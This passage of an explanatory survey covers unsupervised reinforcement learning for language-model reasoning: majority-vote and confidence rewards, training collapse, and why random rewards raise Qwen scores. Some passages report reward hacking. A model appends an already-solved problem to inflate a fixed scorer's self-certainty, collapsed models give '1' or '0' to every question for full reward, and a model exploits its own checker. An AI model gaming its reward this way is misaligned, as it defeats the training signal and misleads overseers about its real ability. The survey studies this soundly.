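$$r_{\text{vote}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{ans}(y)=\operatorname{maj}(Y)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

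Voting needs short answers that a program can match, such as numbers. A method called EMPO instead groups $G$ rollouts by meaning and pays each one according to the size of its cluster $C(y)$:

$$r_{\text{cluster}}(x,y)=\frac{|C(y)|}{G}$$

If three answers have shares of 40%, 35% and 25%, their rewards are 1, 0 and 0 under voting, and 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 under clustering. Clustering gives the smaller groups some reward, but the largest still gets the most. Both rewards reach their maximum of 1 when every rollout gives the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.

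### Test-Time Reinforcement Learning

The best-known agreement method is Test-Time Reinforcement Learning (TTRL), which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, applied to the questions of a benchmark without using its answers. It works as follows:

1. The model writes 64 rollouts for a question.
2. The most frequent final answer becomes the label.
3. Of the 64 rollouts, 32 go into training. Each gets the majority-vote reward.
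4. GRPO turns these rewards into advantages and updates the model.
5. The next pass over the questions uses the updated model, so the labels can change. The team made 10 passes over MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and 80 over the much smaller AIME 2024.

Zuo and colleagues trained a model on each benchmark separately and then tested it on the same questions. The table gives the average accuracy of a single answer, in per cent, before and after training.

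| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The baseline here is the untrained model, which is easy to beat. For a harder comparison, Zuo and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same MATH-500 questions with their true answers, and TTRL came close to that result. Training with TTRL on one benchmark also raised scores on the others, so the model had not merely memorised its own votes.

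Some of the gain came from changes in how the model wrote its answers rather than from better mathematics. When Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty, the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9% of the easiest problems right and 36.3% of the medium ones. A lack of mathematical ability can't explain the lower score on easier problems. The untrained model probably rambled and often failed to finish with a readable answer. After training, it got 71.2% of the easiest problems right, and its average answer to them fell from 2,339 tokens to 624. The gain was 45.4 points on the easiest problems and 16.8 on the hardest.

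TTRL works on AIME 2024 even though the vote by Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially picked the right answer for only 37% of the questions. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to a "lucky hit", where the label is wrong but a rollout with a different wrong answer still gets the correct reward of 0. The wrong answers were widely scattered, so 92% of the rewards matched those a true answer key would have given.

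Reward accuracy can be high even when every answer that earns a positive reward is wrong. Suppose that of 64 rollouts, 10 share a wrong answer, 3 are right and 51 are wrong in different ways. The 51 correctly get 0, so 80% of the rewards are accurate, but only the 10 that share a wrong answer get a positive reward. If all 64 entered the GRPO update, each of those 10 would have an advantage of +2.3, while each right one would have −0.4. The accuracy of the positive rewards would be a better guide to what the model is being trained towards.

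### Intuitor and entropy minimisation

Confidence rewards don't require extracting answers or voting on them. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) uses self-certainty as the reward in a method called Intuitor. The model writes seven solutions to each problem, and GRPO uses the self-certainty of each solution as its reward, whatever answer it reaches. The main runs used 7,500 problems from the MATH training set and a KL penalty with $\beta=0.005$.

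The table shows the results for the base model Qwen2.5-3B, in per cent. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, LiveCodeBench contains programming tasks, and CRUXEval-O tests whether a model can predict the output of short programs.

| Training on MATH | GSM8K | MATH-500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| GRPO with the true answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
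| GRPO with the majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Intuitor | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

Zhao and colleagues describe Intuitor as matching supervised training in mathematics and generalising better to code. In this table, it is two to three points behind in mathematics. It leads on LiveCodeBench, but that lead depends on the model and training set-up. Without the KL penalty, Intuitor scored 8.1% on LiveCodeBench, less than the untrained model. With Qwen2.5-7B and a revised set-up, it scored 19.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 20.0% for GRPO with true answers, but equalled or beat GRPO in mathematics.

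As with TTRL, part of the improvement comes from learning to respond properly. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.2% on GSM8K before training, because it answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense, and 71.1% after training with Intuitor. Llama-3.2-3B-Base also started near zero, on MATH, but did not improve. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to its unfamiliarity with the chat format.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a fixed scorer, using the original base model to judge the self-certainty of answers from the model being trained. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learnt to append another problem that it had already solved, which raised its score while accuracy collapsed. This did not happen when the current model scored its own answers, though longer runs can fail even then.

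Entropy minimisation has produced similar results. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on mathematics and science tests across several families of models. The largest gains were on Qwen2.5-Math models that initially scored near zero because they followed instructions badly. Confidence in the last few tokens of a response correlated most strongly with accuracy. All the models were instruction-tuned, so some may already have had human preference training. Intuitor's runs on Qwen2.5 base models are a cleaner test of training without human preference data.

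These papers use different models and settings, which makes the rewards hard to compare. *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested them under one set-up, training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct on MATH and averaging its accuracy over six mathematics tests. The untrained model scored 33.2%. Training raised this to 34.8% with Intuitor, 35.7% with entropy minimisation, 38.1% with the majority vote and 38.3% with GRPO using true answers. The order was the same with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The small differences mean little, because Huang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and a single question on either of the two AIME tests is worth 3.3 points of that test's score. But with both models the majority vote did clearly better than the confidence rewards, and nearly as well as true answers.

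### What the majority vote optimises

A vote can stand in for an answer key because both pay 1 for one answer and 0 for the rest. The closed-form optimum from the first section shows what happens when the voted answer is wrong. He and colleagues apply it to one update at a time, with the current policy $\pi_k$ taking the place of the starting model:

$$\pi_{k+1}^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z_k(x)}\,\pi_k(y\mid x)\,e^{r_{\text{vote}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

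The exponential equals $e^{1/\beta}$ for rollouts that end in the majority answer and 1 for all others. Let $p_k$ be the total probability of the majority answer. Adding up the rollouts that lead to it gives

$$p_{k+1}^*=\frac{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}}{p_k\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p_k}\qquad\text{and so}\qquad\frac{p_{k+1}^*}{1-p_{k+1}^*}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p_k}{1-p_k}$$

Each full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. The truth of the answer appears nowhere in the formula.

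Suppose $\beta=1$, so the odds grow by a factor of 2.72 each time, and that the most common answer is wrong but only slightly more common than the right one.

| Full updates | Wrong majority answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

Before any updates, a user who samples eight answers has a 97% chance of getting at least one right. After three updates, the chance is 28%. If the right answer had started as the most likely answer instead of the second most likely, the same updates would have raised its probability from 40% to 93%. This movement of probability towards answers the model already favoured is called sharpening.

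Real training moves more slowly because one gradient step covers only part of the distance to the optimum. If it covers a tenth, the first update takes the wrong answer from 0.40 to 0.42 instead of to 0.64. He et al. measured this by training on single problems with 1,024 rollouts per vote. On one problem, the majority answer's share rose from 12.7% at the first step to 39.4% at the tenth, 91.1% at the twentieth and 99.8% at the fiftieth.

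Their theorem says that the majority answer's share converges to 1 under two assumptions:

- **Majority stability:** the answer that wins the first vote also wins every later one.
- **Effective learning:** every update raises the winner's share. The proof needs slightly more than this, namely that each update covers at least some fixed fraction of the distance to the full update. Otherwise the steps could shrink so fast that the share stopped short of 1.

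The convergence is geometric, so near the end each update multiplies the probability left on other answers by at most a fixed factor below 1. For full updates, this factor is $e^{-1/\beta}$, or about 0.37 with $\beta=1$. In the limit, the policy is the starting model restricted to rollouts that end in the winning answer. Different ways of reaching that answer keep their initial relative probabilities, and under the theorem, no new ones appear.

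In the derivation, the reference model for the KL penalty changes along with the policy. If the reference were always the original model, the optimum with $\beta=1$ would stay at 0.64. But a fixed reference offers little protection at the values of $\beta$ people use. With $\beta=0.005$, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the odds can still grow by a factor of $e^{200}$.

Majority stability is the more doubtful assumption. With the shares in the table, the right answer gets more votes than the wrong one in about 36% of votes with 8 rollouts and about 30% with 64, assuming the other answers are too scattered to win. An early win improves an answer's odds in the next vote, so chance can decide the outcome when the shares are close. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training should account for how reliable the vote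 is on each prompt.

He et al. prove the theorem only for the majority vote. The one-step optimum for the average log probability has a similar effect. It raises each rollout's probability to the power $1+\frac{1}{\beta|y|}$ and rescales the results. With $\beta=0.1$ and two possible answers of ten tokens each, this squares the probabilities, so 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. Self-certainty has no such simple rule, because a more probable rollout doesn't always earn a higher reward. He et al. expect it to sharpen the model too, but say it needs a separate analysis.

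### Training on one problem at a time

To test whether intrinsic rewards correct mistakes or only reinforce them, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time. Each run lasted 100 epochs with eight rollouts per update, and the reward was the average log probability. They tracked the model's top answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable token.

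Training changed whether the top answer was correct in only 3 of the 25 cases. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. In the other 22, the model became more confident, but whether its top answer was correct didn't change. The three changes depended on which rollout earned the highest reward. In the two cases that improved, that rollout was usually correct even though the top answer was wrong at first. In the case that got worse, that rollout alternated between right and wrong.

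Another experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that training only strengthens existing answers. He and colleagues took six problems on which the highest-reward rollout was mostly wrong and trained the model on each separately. They then tested it on two problems not used in this training. Its top answers to both changed from wrong to right, even though the training rewarded mistakes on the original six.

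This probably happens because the updates change parameters that the model uses for all problems, making it more decisive in general, which helps when its most confident reasoning is correct. However, the two test problems were the same two that had gone from wrong to right in the experiment with 25. There was already evidence that greater confidence would fix them, so we can't tell how often the effect would occur on problems chosen at random. Even meaningless rewards can raise scores in some models, so an improvement on other problems doesn't prove that the reward carried useful information.

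### What a model can gain from its own agreement

The most dependable gain is that a single answer becomes about as accurate as a vote among many samples. If the right answer is the most frequent one but has only 40% of the probability, a user would normally need many samples to identify it. Sharpening moves its probability towards 100%, so one sample is enough. On its own, this could raise accuracy only to the level the model reached by voting before this training.

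After TTRL training, the average accuracy of a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC was more than 20 points above the untrained model's accuracy with a majority vote over 16 answers. Majority stability must have failed on many questions, because this could hardly have happened if the majority answers had never changed. When a model trains on many questions at once, learning to finish its answers or to use a reliable method on one question can turn a wrong majority into a right one on another. The experiment by He and colleagues with unseen problems also suggests this. The theorem describes the reward's effect on a single question in isolation, so it doesn't limit what training on many questions can do.

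In either case, the model must already use the correct method often enough for it to appear in rollouts. The reward is the same whether the majority is correct or shares a mistake. Huang and colleagues give the example of finding the number from 0 to 17 that leaves the same remainder as −11213141 when divided by 18. The right answer is 13, but most of the model's rollouts said 4, so the vote gave full reward to 4 and none to 13. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular mistake's share of the vote grows from round to round.

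Researchers have proposed many repairs. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that a vote discards the information in minority rollouts. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer as correct only when agreement is strong, and also labels some answers as wrong. Huang and colleagues add a bonus for rare answers when the rollouts disagree. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct averaged 38.5% with this bonus and 38.1% with the plain vote. Such changes can delay a bad consensus, but a bonus for rarity helps a rare mistake as much as a rare correct answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses an outside tool to check answers before the vote. The tool adds evidence from outside the model, so it can overturn a confident majority, but the reward is then no longer purely intrinsic.

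## Why do the gains from self-agreement turn into losses?

Training a model on its own majority vote or confidence usually raises accuracy at first. If training continues long enough on a large set of problems, accuracy falls, sometimes to zero, while the reward keeps rising. Researchers call this collapse, and sharpening explains only part of it.

### What happens in long runs

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 competition mathematics problems, using the majority vote as the reward in one run and the true answers in another. For a while, the model trained on the majority vote did as well as or better than the one trained on true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023. Then its accuracy on these tests fell while the vote reward kept rising. Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts that get the same reward from the vote as they would from an answer key,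 also fell.

To test whether poor settings caused the decline, the team varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts for five intrinsic rewards. Some of these choices affected when the decline began, but it eventually occurred under nearly every setting. A longer run with the most stable settings still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes over the problems.

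The five rewards failed in different ways:

- With the majority vote and with self-certainty, accuracy declined slowly, and neither run collapsed within one pass over the problems.
- With the probability of the whole rollout, answers became very short.
- With token entropy and with the average log probability, the model padded its answers with repeated text.

The formulas in the previous section predict both the short answers and the repetition. He et al. suggest the average log probability as a likely fix for short answers, but it is one of the rewards that led to repetition, so it may only replace one problem with the other. The majority vote does not use length or token probabilities, so its decline needs a different explanation.

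### What sharpening leaves unexplained

Suppose the right answer has 50% of the probability on half of all problems and wins the majority vote there. On the other half, it has 20% and loses to a wrong answer. A single sampled answer is then right 35% of the time. If training raises the probability of every winning answer to 100%, accuracy rises to 50% and stays there. Sharpening alone would therefore make accuracy level off at that of the initial majority vote.

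*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a result similar to the theorem in the previous section. It shows that the vote reward drives the probability of the most probable answer to 1, and gives this as the reason performance collapses. The proof explains why a wrong majority answer stays wrong, but not why a collapsing model also starts to fail problems that its majority had answered correctly.

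When He and colleagues ran seven models with deliberately aggressive settings, reward accuracy fell below 1% in all of them. Scattered wrong answers would have kept it high, as they did in TTRL. In practice, reward accuracy comes close to zero only when nearly all rollouts agree on a wrong answer to nearly every problem. If the initial majority had been right on even a tenth of the problems and had stayed the same, reward accuracy would have settled at about 10%.

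So the majorities must have changed, contrary to the theorem's assumption of majority stability. He et al. checked this assumption on four problems, but they trained on each one separately, so training on one problem could not affect the answers to another. In a large dataset, the model reaches most problems after training on others, and what it learnt from those affects its answers.

### The same answer to every question

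In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote of 32 rollouts per problem. Accuracy on held-out competition questions at first rose about as fast as in a run that used true answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell, while the run with true answers kept improving. At the same point, the vote reward and the KL divergence from the base model both jumped. After 1,200 steps, the collapsed model responded to every prompt with incoherent text and the final answer "1".

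Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before training had gone through the whole set once. Repeating the same problems too often therefore can't have caused the decline.

Shafayat and colleagues point out that giving the same answer to every question is an optimal policy under this reward and earns exactly as much as always answering correctly. The policy that training reaches depends on which of the two is easier to learn, and a constant answer may well be easier when the problems are hard.

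On a difficult problem, 32 rollouts may give nearly as many different answers, so two or three votes can be enough to win. A common small number such as 0 or 1 could win on many such problems. Each win would make that number more likely on every problem, whereas the right answers differ from problem to problem and don't reinforce each other. This mechanism fits the results, but nobody has traced it through a training run.

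A model can keep its mathematical ability for a time after the collapse. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) shows two rollouts from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. One correctly calculates that a solution needs 68.4 grams of sucrose, and the other correctly derives the maximum speed of a wheel. Both then give 0 as the final answer and receive the full reward. The vote depends only on the final answer, so training can separate that answer from the reasoning before it, and the vote doesn't limit how incoherent the reasoning becomes.

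### When wrong labels cancel out

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation for why training on votes can work even though problems influence each other this strongly. Each update combines the gradients from many problems, and the paper reports that a problem's own gradient accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label therefore has little effect on its own problem. The overall effect of many wrong labels depends on whether their errors push the parameters in the same direction.

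They tested this by scoring one set of Qwen3-1.7B-Base rollouts with different rewards and comparing each reward's update with the update from true answers. In the table, an agreement of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and a negative value means they point in opposing directions. The values include a correction for sampling noise, so they can slightly exceed 1.

| Reward | Rollouts with a wrong reward | Agreement with the true update |
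|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True answers, some rewards flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True answers, some rewards flipped according to length | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same length rule, with more flips | 31.4% | −0.13 |

The length rule marked the longest correct rollouts as wrong and the shortest wrong ones as correct. When the share of errors was the same, random mistakes cancelled out but systematic ones spoilt the update. The majority vote's errors were as unrelated to each other as a random reward's.

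This also explains how training on votes can correct a wrong majority. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with votes and tested it on 134 hard problems not used in training. The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 training steps, the majority was correct on 13 of those 66, about three times as many as chance variation between samples would produce. Only 4.4% of the initially correct majorities became wrong.

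By the same reasoning, training should fail when a default answer wins the vote on many problems, because the resulting errors share a direction and larger batches would not remove them. Wilson and colleagues did not observe a collapse, but their runs were short and there were signs of trouble. Errors from different steps were slightly aligned, the share of responses with a readable answer fell from 84% at step 8 to 75% at step 20, and entropy rose sharply after step 15, which they did not analyse. Training with votes raised the accuracy of a 64-answer vote on MATH-500 from 74.7% to 77.2%, while training with true answers raised it to 84.5%.

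### How confidence rewards lose correct answers

Confidence rewards act on every token, so they can damage the reasoning directly. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained several Qwen base models on MATH with self-certainty, token entropy and average log probability as rewards. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined, sometimes to below its starting level, though a Qwen2.5-Math model kept improving.

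Their breakdown of Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH-500 separates mathematics from formatting. The counts add up to 495 or 496, so a few responses are missing.

| Steps | Right, correct format | Right, wrong format | Wrong, correct format | Wrong, wrong format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 169 | 36 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 204 | 2 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 233 | 2 |

In the first 20 steps, the number of right answers in the correct format rose by 28, but the total number of right answers fell from 291 to 289. The whole gain came from formatting. In the next 20 steps there was almost no formatting left to fix, and the total fell to 261. (The paper prints 235 as this total, apparently because it swapped the totals for right and wrong answers.)

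Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss to a decline in words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which often mark a change of direction or a further step in an argument. The model tends to be uncertain at these points, so a reward for confidence discourages these words and leaves the model fewer chances to catch mistakes. In Qwen3-1.7B, their frequency fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 steps of self-certainty training.

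The timing fits this explanation less well. In Qwen2.5-3B, the words' frequency fell from 0.007 to 0.004 in the first 20 steps, while the number of right answers hardly changed. It fell only to 0.003 in the next 20 steps, when the model got 28 fewer answers right. The missing words may be a symptom of shallower reasoning rather than its cause. Zhang and colleagues also did not test the majority vote, so their explanation may not apply to it.

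### What delays or prevents collapse

The size of the training set affects whether training collapses. He et al. drew subsets of between 32 and 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps with the majority vote. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The results for 32 and 512 problems were the same across three random draws.

Every run processed 32 problems per step, so the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and about once in the largest. A small set is safer because the rollouts for each problem soon all give the same answer. The advantages are then all zero, so the reward stops changing the model. In a large set, rollouts keep disagreeing on new problems, so training keeps pushing the model towards consistency. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the starting model after 600 steps was 0.057 with 32 problems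 and about twice that with 512.

Training on the test questions is usually safe for the same reason. He et al. trained on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 without their answers, and accuracy rose on these questions and on AIME 2024, then levelled off. Shafayat et al. saw no collapse when training on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, although the model ended up giving a single fixed response to nearly every question. The improvement over a majority vote by the untrained model was fairly small.

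A small training set can be safe even when its labels are wrong. He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the most common answer across 64 rollouts was wrong and had more than 40% of the votes. The majority answer was correct for one or two problems in a few early training steps, and for none after 100 steps. Training made the model more confident in its wrong answers to these problems, but its accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 still rose. The improvement must have come from something other than correct labels.

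For larger sets, Shafayat and colleagues tried several precautions. In one, they kept 1% of DAPO with its true answers and stopped training when accuracy on this sample peaked. This worked well because accuracy on other tests peaked at almost the same time, but it requires true answers for about 170 problems. In another, they trained only on the easiest third of the problems, which prevented collapse for three passes. This needs no labels, because the frequency of the majority answer was good enough for choosing these problems. However, the vote reward soon levelled off at around 0.9, which leaves little to learn from.

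They also took all the labels from the original base model and kept them fixed. A model that gives the same answer to every problem then gets no reward on most of them, because its answers no longer influence the vote. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues were less favourable to fixed labels, finding that they were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but gave a much weaker training signal towards correct answers.

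Keeping the rollouts fixed as well can destroy a model's accuracy. An experiment by He and colleagues sampled eight rollouts for each of 1,024 problems only once, then made 1,024 updates from them. The vote reward reached 1.0, and accuracy on all three competition tests dropped to zero. Training so long on outdated rollouts may do harm whatever the labels, but the result shows that a model can satisfy its training labels completely and still lose its ability to solve other problems.

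Some newer methods change how strongly training penalises disagreement. If seven of eight rollouts agree, GRPO gives the eighth an advantage of −2.6, even if it is the only right one. The weighting that Huang and colleagues proposed in 2026 would reduce this to about −0.25, which gives a minority answer more time to recover. But their reward still reaches its maximum when all rollouts agree, so a policy that always gives the same answer remains optimal.

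### Why some models collapse sooner

Voting works worst for weak models because they rarely produce right answers. *You Need Reasoning to Learn Reasoning* (Roy, Hajimirsadeghi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes in the same way and measured their percentage accuracy on MATH-500.

| Parameters | Before training | Majority vote | Self-certainty | True answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
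| 0.5 billion | 23.4 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 33.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 3.8 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 57.4 |
| 3 billion | 54.2 | 63.8 | 59.6 | 64.4 |
| 7 billion | 58.2 | 73.6 | 72.2 | 73.8 |

The smallest model could learn from true answers, but majority-vote training reduced its accuracy to zero. Early in training, its rollouts for a problem often contained no right answer. But a low starting score does not always mean that a model is too weak. The 1.5-billion-parameter model started at 3.8% and gained almost 50 points. It already scored 55.3% on the easier word problems of GSM8K, so it probably had the ability but failed to present its answers properly.

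A gain on one test can also hide a loss on another. With self-certainty, the 3-billion model improved on MATH-500 but fell from 73.3% to 26.6% on GSM8K.

Including harder problems in the training set also made the smallest model do much worse on MATH-500. Roy and colleagues therefore start with easy problems, add generated ones of known difficulty, and skip any problem on which no two rollouts agree. With these changes, the smallest model reached 32.8% on MATH-500, only a point below its score when trained with true answers.

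Model family and earlier training can affect when a model collapses more than its size does. In runs by He and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lasted until about step 200. A version of the Llama model already trained on demonstrations improved at first and collapsed later. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had been trained on a stronger model's reasoning, kept a reward accuracy above 0.8 throughout.

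This seems to conflict with Zhang et al.'s finding that base models, which start with high entropy, gain more than instruction-tuned ones. He et al. object that base models in both families had higher entropy and collapsed sooner. The two results are compatible, because a base model has more formatting to learn and so can gain more in the first steps, but it may also have less reliable reasoning to keep it from collapsing afterwards.

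### Collapse as a test of a model

He and colleagues measure these differences with the model collapse step, the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% during majority-vote training. Across seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, those that collapsed later also gained more on AIME 2024 from ordinary training with true answers. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the usual method, which compares a model's accuracy on one attempt with its chance of at least one success in 256.

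It also takes less compute. With settings that speed up collapse, the seven models needed 662 steps in total and about 1.2 billion tokens, compared with 6.7 billion tokens for full training with true answers.

The evidence is thin, however. Three of the models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted at least 112, so the correlation may largely reflect a difference between two groups. He and colleagues also say that the measure needs no true answers. The training doesn't use any, but their definition of the collapse step depends on reward accuracy, which is measured against true answers. A version without labels would need another sign of collapse, such as the model giving the same final answer to unrelated problems.

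### Does checking answers avoid the problem?

Many tasks are easier to check than to solve, and this difference is a possible source of better rewards. Shafayat and colleagues use a definition of the generation-verification gap that can be written as

$$\text{gap}=\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n)-\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{gen}}$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{gen}}$ is the accuracy of a single answer and $\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n)$ is the accuracy of the answer that a verifier picks from $n$ candidates. A majority vote can act as the verifier. If single answers are right 50% of the time and the vote 70%, the gap is 20 points. But as training makes the candidates agree, there is less to choose between, and when they are all the same the gap is zero.

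A perfect outside check is more useful than a vote among the model's answers because it can pick out a right answer even when right answers are rare. If each of eight independent answers has a 10% chance of being right, at least one is right 57% of the time. The check would find it, but a vote would often pick a more common wrong answer.

He et al. argue that such checks allow a model to keep improving beyond the limits of intrinsic rewards. They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which given numbers are combined to reach a target, such as making 17 from 2, 5 and 7 (2 × 5 + 7). They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles, rewarding each model according to its own verdict on whether its solution was correct. Both models did much better with this reward than with average log probability. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200, as the model began to exploit weaknesses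 in its own checking, but recovered and stayed above 0.5 while the true success rate kept rising.

This result is encouraging, but the reward was still intrinsic in the sense used here, because the model judged its own answers. A short program could have checked every solution exactly, but the experiment didn't test an outside check. It shows that a model's judgement of a finished answer can be a better reward than its confidence while writing it. The experiment didn't include a comparison with the majority vote, which had been among the most stable intrinsic rewards on DAPO.

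The result also depended on how well the model followed instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learnt with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt. The post-trained Qwen3-1.7B learnt with both, and its score rose from just above 60% to over 80%. However, its post-training may have included human preferences.

The runs with true answers are better evidence for outside checks, because they kept improving on DAPO after the majority vote had failed. A program that checks Countdown solutions or runs code would likewise give no reward for writing "1" every time. It would also give no reward when every rollout fails, so the model can learn from the check only if it sometimes finds a right answer.

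## Why can random or wrong rewards raise scores?

Most of the evidence for confidence and agreement rewards is that test scores rise after training. A rise shows that the reward was informative only if an uninformative reward would not also have raised scores. In one widely used family of models, uninformative rewards often do raise them. Researchers call a reward spurious when it has little, no, or a negative relation to correctness.

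### The same training with five different rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for 300 steps with GRPO. They changed only the rule that decides whether a rollout earns 1 or 0:

- With true answers, a rollout earns 1 if its answer is correct.
- With the majority vote, it must match the most frequent of 64 answers that the model gave before training.
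- With the format reward, it only has to put something in a box, the LaTeX command that marks a final answer.
- With incorrect labels, it must match a wrong answer. The team kept only problems on which the majority vote was wrong and rewarded that vote.
- With random rewards, a coin flip decides.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, tested the same kinds of reward on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using a variant of GRPO. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy before training (in per cent) and the change after training (in percentage points). The first column of results comes from Shao and colleagues and the other two from Wu, Wang and colleagues.

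| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | 40.8 | 32.5 |
| True answers | +29.1 | +30.2 | +6.1 |
| Majority vote | +27.1 | +28.6 | +5.2 |
| Format | +13.8 | +14.5 | −1.0 |
| Incorrect labels | +24.1 | +16.2 | −6.1 |
| Random | +21.4 | +16.7 | −5.7 |

Rewarding Qwen2.5-Math-7B by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain that came from rewarding correct answers. Llama got worse with the same random reward. The OLMo models that Shao and colleagues tested stayed roughly flat with spurious rewards and improved clearly only when correct answers were rewarded.

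Gains from incorrect labels are easier to explain than gains from coin-flip rewards. A rollout that never reaches a readable answer can't match any label, so even a wrong label rewards the model for finishing properly. A coin flip rewards rollouts regardless of whether they finish. If four of eight rollouts happen to earn 1, GRPO gives them an advantage of +1 and the others −1. This changes the model, but over many flips the changes should cancel out. Shao and colleagues got similar gains, though at different speeds, when they set the chance of a reward to 0.1%, 30% or 70%, and no change when they set it to zero.

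### Clipping favours what is already likely

Shao and colleagues at first left the mechanism open. In their revision of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits the size of each update. For each token, GRPO maximises

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat A,\;\operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A\big),\qquad \rho=\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}}{\pi_{\text{old}}}$$

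where $\rho$ is the token's new probability divided by its old one. Suppose $\varepsilon=0.2$. Once a token's probability has risen by more than 20%, a positive advantage has no further effect, but a negative one still lowers it. With random rewards both signs are equally likely, so the average push is downwards. Once the probability has fallen by more than 20%, the average push is upwards.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows with an example why this isn't neutral. For a token that starts at 50%, the limits are 40% and 60%. For a token that starts at 85%, they are 68% and 102%. No probability can reach 102%, so only the lower limit takes effect, and on average the token's probability is never pushed down. Likely tokens therefore tend to become likelier. This is the same sharpening described in earlier sections, but it happens without any reward for confidence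 or agreement.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute part of this account. They derive a bound on how much clipping adds to an update and conclude that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal. They agree that clipping lowers entropy, but find that lower entropy alone doesn't guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama models, which conflicts with the table above. Some of the models they tested had learnt from a stronger model's output, which may explain the difference. They also cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made performance worse.

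In both accounts, clipping can make a model's outputs less random. Whether this raises the model's score depends on what it already tends to do.

### Reasoning in code

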